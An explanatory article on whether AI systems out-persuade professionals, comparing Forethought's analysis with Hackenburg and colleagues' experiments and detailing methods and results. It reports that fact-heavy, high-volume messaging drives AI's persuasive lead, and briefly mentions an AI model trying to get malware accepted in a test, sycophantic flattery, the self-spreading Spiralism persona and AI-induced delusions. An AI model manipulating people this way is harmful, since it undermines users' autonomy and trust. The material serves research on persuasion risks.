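# Do AI systems persuade better than professionals? Forethought's October 2026 analysis and the evidence behind it

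## What did Forethought conclude, and what does it mean by persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, want or do. Researchers study it because persuasion can affect the results of elections, public health campaigns, sales and fundraising. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) list earlier experiments in which conversations with chatbots changed voting preferences, weakened or strengthened belief in conspiracy theories, and got people to sign petitions and give money.

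Two publications from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI systems persuade better than professionals. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI changed minds more effectively than both professional canvassers (people paid to win support or donations through direct conversation) and some of the world's best competitive debaters. In October, the research organisation Forethought published an analysis by Linch that places AI persuasion below the level of the median professional. Linch largely accepts the experiments. The disagreement comes from what Linch counts as persuasion and from how much weight a small set of experiments should carry.

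### Forethought and Linch

Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford that works on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It is funded by private donors, and its *About us* page lists "superhuman persuasion", automated militaries and new bioweapons among the things that may become real this decade. Forethought says it started in mid-2024, and its four cofounders are Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. According to Forethought's *Linch Zhang* page, Zhang is a visiting scholar there, manages grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, and used to work at the think tank Rethink Priorities and as a software engineer at Google. An organisation that thinks superhuman persuasion may arrive soon has no obvious motive to play down current systems' abilities, which makes its fairly modest conclusion more interesting.

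*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) appeared in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, on 5 October 2026 and describes the situation in September. Linch says the reason for writing it was that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Linch also believes that more persuasive AI is dangerous and has few benefits, and therefore ends by calling for more and better studies and warning that AI companies might start training their models to score highly on persuasion tests.

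### A broad definition

Linch uses "persuasion" to mean a loose family of abilities centred on "directed social influence and manipulation", which means shifting someone's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. The family includes arguing with one person about one claim, mass persuasion, building a relationship over months, capturing attention, deception, inventing an ideology or a religion, and making a subject so unpleasant that people avoid thinking about it.

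An appendix gives a more formal version. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Forethought adapts this, so that persuasive ability becomes the ability to use social influence to achieve a broad range of goals in a wide range of environments. Several things then count that a narrower definition would leave out:

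- True but selective statements, including the case where a persuader decides which tests to run according to which results would help.
- Changing what people think other people believe. Linch's example is a coup, where officers who expect everyone else to go along will go along too, and the belief makes itself true.
- Choosing whom to approach, what to persuade them of, and which ideas are contagious enough to spread without further effort.
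- Flattery and slanted omissions that come out of a model's training, even if the model in no sense knows that it is doing this.

Linch's definition of persuasion excludes neutral, carefully vetted encyclopaedia articles and random errors with no slant. Linch also leaves out influence through behaviour rather than communication, such as an AI tampering with its own test results, and sets aside attempts to persuade AI systems. The analysis is mainly about what models can do, and only marginally about what they are inclined to do.

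Linch also tries to separate skill from circumstance. The number of people who talk to an AI is not part of its persuasive ability, just as a person's wealth is not part of their intelligence. If people trust an AI on medicine because it helped cure a disease, that trust does not count as persuasive skill. Threatening someone with a gun does not count either, since nearly anyone holding the gun would get the same result. Blackmail does count, because the result depends heavily on whom the blackmailer picks, what they demand and how they put it.

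Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion differently, as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. He distinguishes this from manipulation, which works by deceiving people. Linch's definition of persuasion would include a chatbot that invents a personal tragedy to win an argument, which Simon would call manipulation. Linch also excludes the wholly even-handed presentation of facts, which some of the academic literature calls "rational persuasion" and which is close to the core of Simon's definition. Both definitions include honest advocacy, where someone argues for a side with real reasons, and much of the experimental work studies this or something close to it.

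### Four tiers and a best guess

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers and calls them crude:

- **Median human.** The ordinary person.
- **Median professional, on task.** A middling salesperson making a sale, a marketer marketing, a writer writing a book, a diplomat negotiating.
- **Peak human.** Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, Donald Trump on television and in tweets, the best comedians at comedy.
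- **Genuinely superhuman.** Meaningfully better than all of these in several important respects.

The words "on task" set a demanding standard. To reach the second tier on every task, an AI would have to match salespeople at selling and diplomats at negotiating, and beating a salesperson at negotiating would not be enough.

Linch's best guess is that AI persuasion, in this broad sense, is now between the first tier and the second. The article describes the frontier as jagged, meaning that models are much better at some persuasive tasks than others, and the guess is a central estimate across all of them. Linch holds it with moderate confidence. The experiments raise the estimate, as does the suspicion that tests fail to elicit everything the newest models can do. A general impression of the world outside the laboratory lowers it, because the effects, reach and prevalence of AI persuasion seem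 much smaller there than one would expect from professional-level ability. Linch gives this impression more weight than the experiments.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Linch is discounting evidence from experiments like the first of four by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers showed each persuadee (the person whose mind the persuader tries to change) one of ten British policy stances and asked how far they agreed with it on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a persuader, either a human or an AI, and the two exchanged text messages. The median conversation ran to six turns (each a message and a reply) and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the same stance again.

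People's answers drift when a researcher asks twice, because they have had time to think or they place the slider a little differently. The difference between the two ratings therefore includes some change that persuasion didn't cause. To measure that change, a further group has a control conversation, which in this experiment was a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talk to an AI persuader, and from 40 to 42 among people who have the control conversation. The first group would have risen 2 points anyway, so the AI's attitude effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points (pp). If a third group talks to a human persuader and rises from 40 to 47, the human's effect is 7 − 2 = 5 pp, and the AI's advantage over the human is 10 − 5 = 5 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compare the ratings after the conversation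 and adjust statistically for the ratings before it. This gives the same answer when all the groups start from the same place, as they do here.

An effect of 10 pp is an average change. Everyone might have moved ten points, or one person in five might have moved fifty while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Researchers usually also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. If the interval for the gap between two persuaders lies wholly above zero, chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

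Random assignment lets a researcher conclude that the conversation caused the difference between the groups. If persuadees could choose whom to talk to, those who picked the AI might be younger, more curious or more willing to change their minds, and their openness would make the AI look more persuasive than it is. When a computer assigns people at random, the groups are otherwise similar on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure. Some chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

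Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Otherwise, a team could test twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty will show an effect by chance even when there is none. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments.

Even with both safeguards, a well-run experiment of this type gives a trustworthy answer only about a roughly 15-minute text conversation with a stranger who has agreed to take part, on a topic someone else chose.

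### Why Linch trusts the outside world more

Linch argues that if AI systems could persuade at a professional level, striking cases should turn up all over marketing, sales and diplomacy. Few people are looking for such cases and there are no good measurements, so their absence from any one industry means little, but Linch finds their absence from all of these industries at once much harder to explain away.

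Persuasion-heavy industries seem to have taken up AI at about the same rate as other office work, and no specialised product has caught on there as the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code have with programmers. Linch acknowledges that this is an impression and would welcome direct measurements of uptake. An analysis that Forethought cites found that AI-written cold emails (unsolicited sales messages to strangers) still did worse than human-written ones as of March 2026. Attackers who use AI also seem to break into computers far more often than they trick people into giving them access. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos tried to persuade an open-source software project to accept malware, and failed. Linch puts little weight on this single failure and more on the general rarity of such attempts. Linch reasons that safety training discourages ordinary hacking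 at least as strongly as persuasion of this kind, so models that avoid persuasion probably do so because they estimate that it is less likely to work.

Linch considers it possible but very unlikely that successful persuasion is happening in secret, at least on a large scale, because big covert operations leave traces and current models do not seem good enough at long-term planning to run them.

Linch can believe that the newest models match professional persuaders and the world has yet to catch up, but not that this was true of the models of two years ago. AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, so somebody would have noticed by now if the 2024 models had been that persuasive. Linch also sees no sign of a leap since then. In the comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model first released in May 2024, performs about as well as models from late 2025 and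 early 2026. Scores on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, have risen smoothly and not very far. But the comparison used a later update of GPT-4o, which Linch guesses dates from March 2025, so it covers less time than the original release date suggests.

A footnote tentatively explains this flatness. Early chatbots learned from human ratings of their answers, which may have made them unusually persuasive, and newer training methods have added little. Linch gives a probability of about 30% that the most persuasive model ever released to the public, in the broad sense, is the April 2025 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after about a week for excessive flattery.

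The argument relies on "reach" and "prevalence", which depend partly on circumstance, and the appendix distinguishes circumstance from skill. Reach and prevalence can still be evidence of skill, but only indirectly, and how strong that evidence is remains open to dispute.

### The notable exceptions

Linch grants that the impression of small effects has "some notable exceptions". The article never lists them under that name, but its section on real-world evidence describes four cases that fit:

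- Three fifths of the winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize were mostly AI-generated, according to Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text.
- A good many leading publications on the newsletter platform Substack carried articles in April 2026 that were entirely AI-generated. The technology category had the highest share, at 28%.
- Spiralism is a movement that Linch describes as a new religion, ideology or collective psychosis. Users steered GPT-4o into a particular persona, which then wrote text and told people to post it online. The posts drew other copies of GPT-4o into the same persona and brought in more human followers.
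- In cases of "AI psychosis", people develop delusions in the course of long exchanges with a chatbot.

Some of these examples have much more to do with persuasion than others. Linch concedes that the prize may be far from a typical case, and the Substack figure measures how much AI text writers publish, not how many readers it convinces. The article relies most on Spiralism. Linch argues that AI has passed the median professional in at least some respects, though not the human peak, because most would-be prophets never found a religion as popular. Linch calls AI psychosis another untypical example, but counts it as some evidence because one person rarely induces psychosis in another. The definition matters for both Spiralism and AI psychosis, since neither would obviously count as persuasion if the term covered only giving reasons.

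### How the title and the guess fit together

The article's best guess is that AI persuades below the professional level, which seems to clash with the first half of its title, though the full title ends "but (probably) not in the world". Linch explains that the guess covers the whole family of persuasive abilities, weighted by social and economic importance, and that AI still does worse than professionals at many of them. The experiments tested written argument in a single session, with a short time horizon and a result that is easy to check, and one should expect language models to be unusually good at these parts of persuasion. Linch thinks the contests may well be fair within those limits. They may even understate the models' abilities, since the models could do better with bigger budgets, more supporting software and permission to lie.

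Both statements can be true at once. Suppose persuasion consisted of ten equally important jobs, and AI beat the median professional at two of them, written argument and short text chats, but fell between the ordinary person and the professional at the other eight. Tests of only those two jobs would correctly show AI winning, even though AI would be worse than the professional at the typical job. Linch gives neither a full list of jobs nor any weights, so nobody can recompute the guess. A reader who thinks written conversation already makes up a large share of the persuasion that matters could accept every fact in the article and still place AI in a higher tier.

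The title also suggests a separate idea, that AI loses its advantage even at the same task outside the laboratory. Linch's explanation does not depend on this. An AI could win written arguments everywhere and still rank below professionals overall because it is poor at building relationships or closing a deal. But the cold emails fit that explanation poorly. The human-written emails did better, even though a sales email is short, written and has a result that is easy to count, which makes it close to the kind of task Linch expects models to excel at.

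## Did AI beat professional persuaders in a fair contest?

Before 2026, most comparisons between AI and human persuaders used ordinary people recruited online, and several suggested that chatbots could match or beat them. Beating untrained, unprepared volunteers with little at stake falls far short of the professional standard Linch has in mind. In the Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), lead researcher Kobi Hackenburg says that claims of superhuman persuasion had always lacked a test against skilled and motivated humans.

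Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Studies 1 to 3 measured attitudes to government policies, and Study 4 measured donations to charity. The first version of their paper appeared in June 2026, and the second, dated 9 November, adds a follow-up survey and describes the result more narrowly.

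### One conversation in Study 1

A persuadee might, for example, discuss whether the UK should raise the state pension age, even though some people in demanding jobs would then have to work into their late 60s. They have signed up through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and they earn about £12 an hour. They log on during a four-hour window when human persuaders are also online. They rate the policy on three questions, and the average is their starting attitude. The software then randomly assigns them a human or AI partner, and nobody tells them which.

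The two sides take strict turns. The persuadee can leave after the second turn, and the conversation ends automatically after the tenth, or earlier if either side goes quiet for four minutes. Nobody can copy and paste, which keeps AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and human persuaders cannot type while waiting for a reply. After the second rating, the persuadee also scores the persuader on things such as how strong the arguments were and how understood the persuadee felt. Persuadees can return to discuss other issues, so they had between two and three conversations on average.

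### The human persuaders

The weakest opponents were 132 laypeople from Prolific, whom the researchers chose to resemble the UK population. They had no advance notice of the issues and no practice. The best tenth received a £10 bonus.

The researchers then held a tournament to find out whether some ordinary people are far better at persuasion than others. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people in 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1, and 87 took part. By then, each of these selected laypeople had practiced for about 13 conversations, or three hours, but had learned only whether they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been. They had four days' notice before Study 1.

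The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions, and on average they had competed for 8.9 years. They voted to choose the ten policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, and all the other groups argued for the same ten. The debaters had 21 days' notice, did an average of eight hours of paid research and held about five practice conversations with real persuadees.

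In Study 3, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The canvassers received the issues seven days ahead and could prepare in their own time, but they were not paid to prepare and had no practice conversations.

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. A debater who persuaded as well as AI would have earned about £15 a conversation, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

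AI beat all four groups. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human group | Hourly pay | Group's attitude effect | AI's lead over the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
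| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI's own effect was about 13 pp, calculated by adding a group's effect to AI's lead over that group. The debaters moved people roughly two thirds as far as AI did, and the canvassers a little over half as far. All four intervals for AI's lead are well above zero.

Surprisingly, the canvassers' estimate is slightly below that of the selected laypeople, although the intervals overlap so much that the two groups may have been equally persuasive. Either long experience of canvassing adds little to persuasive skill, or the skill it adds doesn't carry over to typing arguments about policy.

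The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues say Opus 4.6 consistently did best. AI's leads in the table are averages over several models. A campaign that wanted to win would use the best one, so the averages probably understate the lead that model could have had.

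### Could the debaters learn from the AI?

People might catch up with AI by studying it. Exposure to programs that beat the best human players has made people better at board games, and people could likewise get better at persuasion by copying what works for AI. Study 2 tested this with 43 of the 56 debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.

The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions the researchers had given it. They could also reread their own conversations from Study 1, now marked with how far each had moved the persuadee, and ask at any point what the AI would have written in their place. No one had told them before how persuasive they were. They then argued for the same policies again under the same incentives.

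After coaching, the debaters' messages grew by 19%, or about ten words, and they made about one and a half times as many fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their estimated gain in persuasiveness was only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the true gain may well be zero. AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7).

Even a gain of 2.5 pp, the top of the interval, would have left the debaters behind the AI. But eight hours is a short time to learn from a new kind of opponent, so the result is weak evidence of what a year of such practice would do. Study 2 also had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the 1.0 pp gain combines any effect of the tool with the effect of having done the task before. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to human message length and writing speed, which is the main clue to why it won.

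### Why the lead over the debaters appears as both 4.6 and 6.0

Hackenburg and colleagues give two figures for AI's lead over the uncoached debaters, 4.6 pp and 6.0 pp (4.6 to 7.4). Both figures use the same debater conversations but compare them with different AI conversations. For the 4.6 pp figure, the researchers use a single AI estimate that pools Studies 1, 2 and 3. For the 6.0 pp figure, they estimate AI's effect separately in each study and compare the debaters with the AI in Study 1, where the debaters took part.

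The 6.0 pp figure better measures how the debaters did against the AI they actually faced, because random assignment took place within each study. It is also the like-for-like comparison for the 4.1 pp lead after coaching, which uses the AI from Study 2. Comparing 4.6 with 4.1 instead would make it seem that coaching closed almost none of the gap. The drop from 6.0 to 4.1 is larger than the debaters' own gain of 1.0 pp because the AI estimate was also slightly lower in Study 2.

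If AI's pooled effect is lower than its effect in Studies 1 and 2, its effect in Study 3 must have been lower still. AI's 5.9 pp lead over the canvassers uses the pooled estimate, so a comparison within Study 3 alone would probably give a somewhat smaller lead. The 5.9 pp figure is therefore approximate, but Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed each study separately and report no meaningful differences between them, so this is no reason to doubt that AI won.

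### Did anyone beat the AI?

Because a group average can hide exceptional individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for every human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 coached debaters each have one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded AI's average effect of 13.9 pp in those two studies. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater.

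Those estimates are statistically adjusted, because the average debater held only about 18 conversations in Study 1 and people react to the same argument in very different ways. Suppose attitude changes vary between persuadees with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over 18 conversations then has a standard error of 20/√18, or about 4.7 points, so a debater whose true effect is 8 pp could easily score anything from −1 to 17, and some debaters would beat the AI by luck. The researchers therefore used a method that moves each person's score towards their group's average, and moves it further when the score is based on few conversations.

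This method keeps people from ranking high through luck, but it could also hide someone who really is better than AI, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the pull. Three of the 318 estimates were then above AI's by a statistically significant margin. If all 318 had truly been level with AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance, so there is no sign that any individual was really better. Estimated differences between people within a group were generally small, and for the elite debaters the model found no variation beyond what chance would produce. From the spread within each group, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader of the same kind would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. This is evidence about another semifinalist, but much weaker evidence about the politicians and performers whom Linch places in the "peak human" tier, since nobody like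 them took part.

AI also led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers split the people being persuaded in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which produced 49 subgroups. AI's lead was statistically significant in 46 of them.

AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the policy. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, where people tended to oppose the policy, and 3.7 pp at the 75th. This may be partly because someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points, whoever they talk to. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp at the 25th percentile of knowledge, against 5.4 pp at the 75th).

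Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides, which averages don't show. Of the persuadees who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. Some people near the middle of the scale would have crossed it anyway if asked again, and a move from 45 to 55 counts as much as one from 5 to 95. But both complications apply to the AI and human results alike, and the gap remains large. For every hundred opponents, 14 to 24 more switched after talking to AI than after talking to a human.

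### Was the contest fair?

The researchers helped the human side considerably by paying well, offering large prizes and letting the debaters choose the policies. Choosing the policies helped less than it may seem. The debaters had not yet seen how the AI argued, so they picked policies they expected to argue well and could hardly have picked ones on which they would do better than the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the set-up might have favoured AI. Persuadees sometimes had to wait for a free human, but the wait did not change AI's lead. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their performance did not decline. In Studies 1 and 2, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than out of the others, which could distort the result if those who left were the easiest to persuade. The researchers tested this with Lee bounds, a worst-case calculation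 that removes the persuadees from the group with fewer dropouts whose removal would lower that group's result most. AI's lead stayed above zero. Only about 4 to 5% of persuadees dropped out of either study, which limited the possible distortion.

The AI also had an advantage that is harder to dismiss, because its instructions were based on research. In Studies 1 to 3 the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, a strategy that an earlier experiment by several of the same people had found to work best. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by almost 11 points in that experiment, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt. If the difference was about as large here, the instructions account for more than 2 pp of AI's lead. In Study 1 the debaters had neither such research nor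 feedback on which of their own arguments worked.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. A campaign would use the best instructions it could find, so they belong in a test of what AI can do when used skillfully, but not in a test of how persuasive a chatbot is when somebody simply asks it to argue. Study 2 removed much of the imbalance by showing the debaters the AI's instructions, and they still lost.

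The chat window may have handicapped the humans more. Debaters who had spent eight hours on research could not paste in a prepared paragraph or draft their next point while the persuadee was typing. Hackenburg and colleagues say they needed the ban on pasting for a clean comparison, but concede it may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. A professional text-message canvasser would presumably keep a file of good replies. An AI doesn't need one, because it can write a long, detailed answer almost at once. Since speed mattered a great deal, this restriction may have lowered the humans' scores by several points, but none of the four studies measured the size of the effect.

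Typing was a handicap for both groups of experts. Competitive debaters speak, and the canvassers were used to working face to face, where they can see a person's expression, adjust their tone and build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or in person, but they cite two earlier studies as reasons to doubt that the difference is large. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and the other found that attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Neither study compared how persuasive skilled canvassers are in person and by text, so the size of the handicap is unknown.

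The canvassers had a further disadvantage in Study 3 because the task was not their usual work. They work for a fundraising firm and normally ask strangers to donate to a charity. Here they had to argue about the monarchy, Ukraine and the return of the Parthenon Marbles, with no paid research time and no practice on the platform. They therefore don't match Linch's second tier, which is the median professional "on task". Study 4 came closer, because canvassers from the same firm asked for donations to a charity that the firm had raised money for over several years. AI won that contest too, again in text. The sample is also small for a claim about a whole profession, since Study 3 drew on 19 canvassers from one firm, compared with 56 debaters.

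Critics have focused on the people being persuaded. Simon notes that the best evidence for AI's persuasiveness comes from people whom researchers pay to talk to a chatbot. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to listen, while a canvasser first has to get people's attention. Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to take part do not hold their views very strongly. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), adds that people can choose whether to be open to persuasion, and that these studies asked for about 14 minutes of conversation.

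Although AI and the human persuaders had the same paid and attentive audience, this may have affected the comparison between them as well as the size of everyone's effect. First, getting a stranger to stop and listen is a large part of a canvasser's job, and a contest that begins after the stranger has agreed to listen leaves out the part where experience might matter most. Second, payment helps whoever writes more. AI's replies in Study 1 averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54, and the researchers excluded persuadees who failed a test of engagement. Someone earning £12 an hour will probably read 294 words about the two-child benefit cap, but someone waiting for a bus may not, and would then miss most of what made the AI persuasive.

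### A narrower claim in the second version

Hackenburg and colleagues titled the June version of their paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, then changed it in November to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In June they concluded that AI was a more capable conversational persuader than the most prepared and expert humans they could recruit. In November they concluded only that it was more capable in text-based conversation than the experts they had tested. The new wording fits the evidence better, since the experiment didn't include spoken conversation.

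They also warn that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. This matters for Linch's broad definition, which includes relationships built over months. A union representative, a family doctor or a salesperson with regular clients persuades partly through a shared history, and every human persuader in these experiments started without one. So did the AI, but this was less of a disadvantage for the AI because it was competing on what it could write in 15 minutes.

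Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data and code, but only 24 of the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work and employs several of the researchers, does not let the team share the rest, because many contain personal details and because transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were could be used to train more persuasive models. Other researchers can therefore recalculate AI's lead over the canvassers, but they cannot read most of the conversations to judge whether what the canvassers wrote resembles good canvassing.

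## Why did the AI win?

The AI's replies were more than five times as long as the elite debaters', and it sent each one in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds. Over a typical six-turn conversation, that comes to roughly 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues think most of the AI's lead comes from producing more text in a given time. They think a persuader who writes more can make more factual claims, and that more claims shift the other person's view further.

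### Holding the AI to human speed

To test this, the researchers randomly assigned some persuadees in Study 2 to a constrained AI, which had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters had in Study 1. Its targets were 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

Slowing the AI down was easy, because the software could simply hold each message back. Shortening the messages was harder. When the researchers told the models to write about 51 words, some consistently wrote more and others less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

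new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words. Meeting that target in the second half would bring its overall average to 51. The method worked fairly well, and the constrained AI averaged 55 words.

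| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Gap to the unconstrained AI in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters (Study 1) | 54 | 95 | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters (Study 2) | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI (Study 2) | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The interval is consistent with a slight advantage for either side, but not with a lead near 4.1 pp. This is the best evidence for the throughput account, because the researchers imposed the limits and randomly assigned which AI each participant talked to.

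Throughput explains the AI's lead, but not most of its persuasiveness. The unconstrained AI had an average effect of 13.9 pp across Studies 1 and 2, so losing 4.2 pp would still leave it with between 9 and 10 pp. That is larger than the canvassers' 6.9 pp in Study 3, although nobody tested the constrained AI against canvassers directly. Message for message, the AI argued about as well as coached semifinalists of major debating competitions.

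The test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. It may also underestimate how persuasive AI can be in 50 words, because the models were still instructed to persuade by providing information. That suits long replies better than short ones, and a different strategy might have worked better under the limit. The debaters, meanwhile, were slow partly because they had to type in a chat window. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech, so the same people could have made many more points by talking aloud.

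### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues next looked at what the extra words contained. An automated system picked out the checkable claims in every message and looked them up on the web. "Most countries have a higher pension age than ours" would count as a checkable claim even if it were false, but "older workers deserve a rest" would not.

The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. The limits shortened the AI's messages by four fifths but cut its claims by only two thirds. If the conversations had about as many turns as before, the AI partly offset its shorter messages by making more claims per word.

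Across the 13 conditions in Studies 1 and 2, each a human group or a version of the AI, the average number of claims predicted the attitude effect with an R-squared of 0.89. This means that predicting each condition's effect from its number of claims, using the straight line that best fits the data, gives 89% less total squared error than guessing the overall average for every condition. An R-squared of 0 would mean that knowing the number of claims didn't help, and 1 would mean that every condition lay exactly on the line.

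The researchers used a logarithmic scale for claims, on which going from 10 to 20 is as big a step as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. The AI lost 4.2 pp when it went from 37 claims to 12, or about 2.6 pp for each halving.

The R-squared of 0.89 comes from a correlation between 13 averages, which can't establish that making more claims caused the AI's advantage. The conditions with the most claims also had the longest messages and the fastest replies, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly the persuader wrote. Any of these differences could explain the result. Each average also combines between 179 and 1,717 conversations, which hides the differences between individuals, so the figure doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why a particular person changes their mind. Thirteen points are also few, and the fit among humans alone,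 also 0.89, rests on even fewer. Studies 1 and 2 had only four human groups, and four points can fall close to a line by chance.

When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found that humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than AI when they excluded the constrained AI (−3.0 to 1.1 for the human–AI difference), and 1.4 pp more persuasive when they included it (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither figure differs reliably from zero, so little of AI's lead remains once the number of claims is equal. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. An interested persuadee who keeps talking gives any persuader room for more claims, and may also be easier to persuade.

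The persuadees' own ratings support the same conclusion, though less strongly. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned. They also rated it 6 to 7 points lower on enjoyment and on feeling understood, though it seemed more human to them. The researchers conclude that the limits mainly took away information. That is plausible, but people who changed their minds less may have rated the arguments lower for that reason alone.

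### Why would more claims persuade?

Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between them:

- Each claim may add a little to the persuadee's agreement.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that this persuadee finds convincing.
- People may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

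They also suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less time to think of objections, though their follow-up survey months later gives some reason to doubt this.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people respond to the number of arguments, weak or false claims should work nearly as well as good ones. If they are persuaded by the one argument that suits them, an AI that knows something about them should find it sooner and be much more persuasive. An earlier study had tested the effect of personal information.

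### The Levers study

Several of the same researchers had identified information as the key to AI persuasion a year earlier. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in the journal *Science* that December, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). In all, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participants. The study had no human persuaders, but the researchers predicted that AI might surpass even elite ones because it can produce so much information almost instantly.

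The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, a strategy they chose again for the 2026 contest, made it 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 percentage points. Deep canvassing (drawing out and listening to someone's views before arguing) and moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) did worse than the basic instruction, despite their good reputation among campaigners and psychologists.

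This could just mean that AI is bad at listening and at appealing to values, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The 2026 contest offers a partial check, because in 71% of human conversations the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 pp (4.4 to 7.6). But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who chose facts may have differed in other ways.

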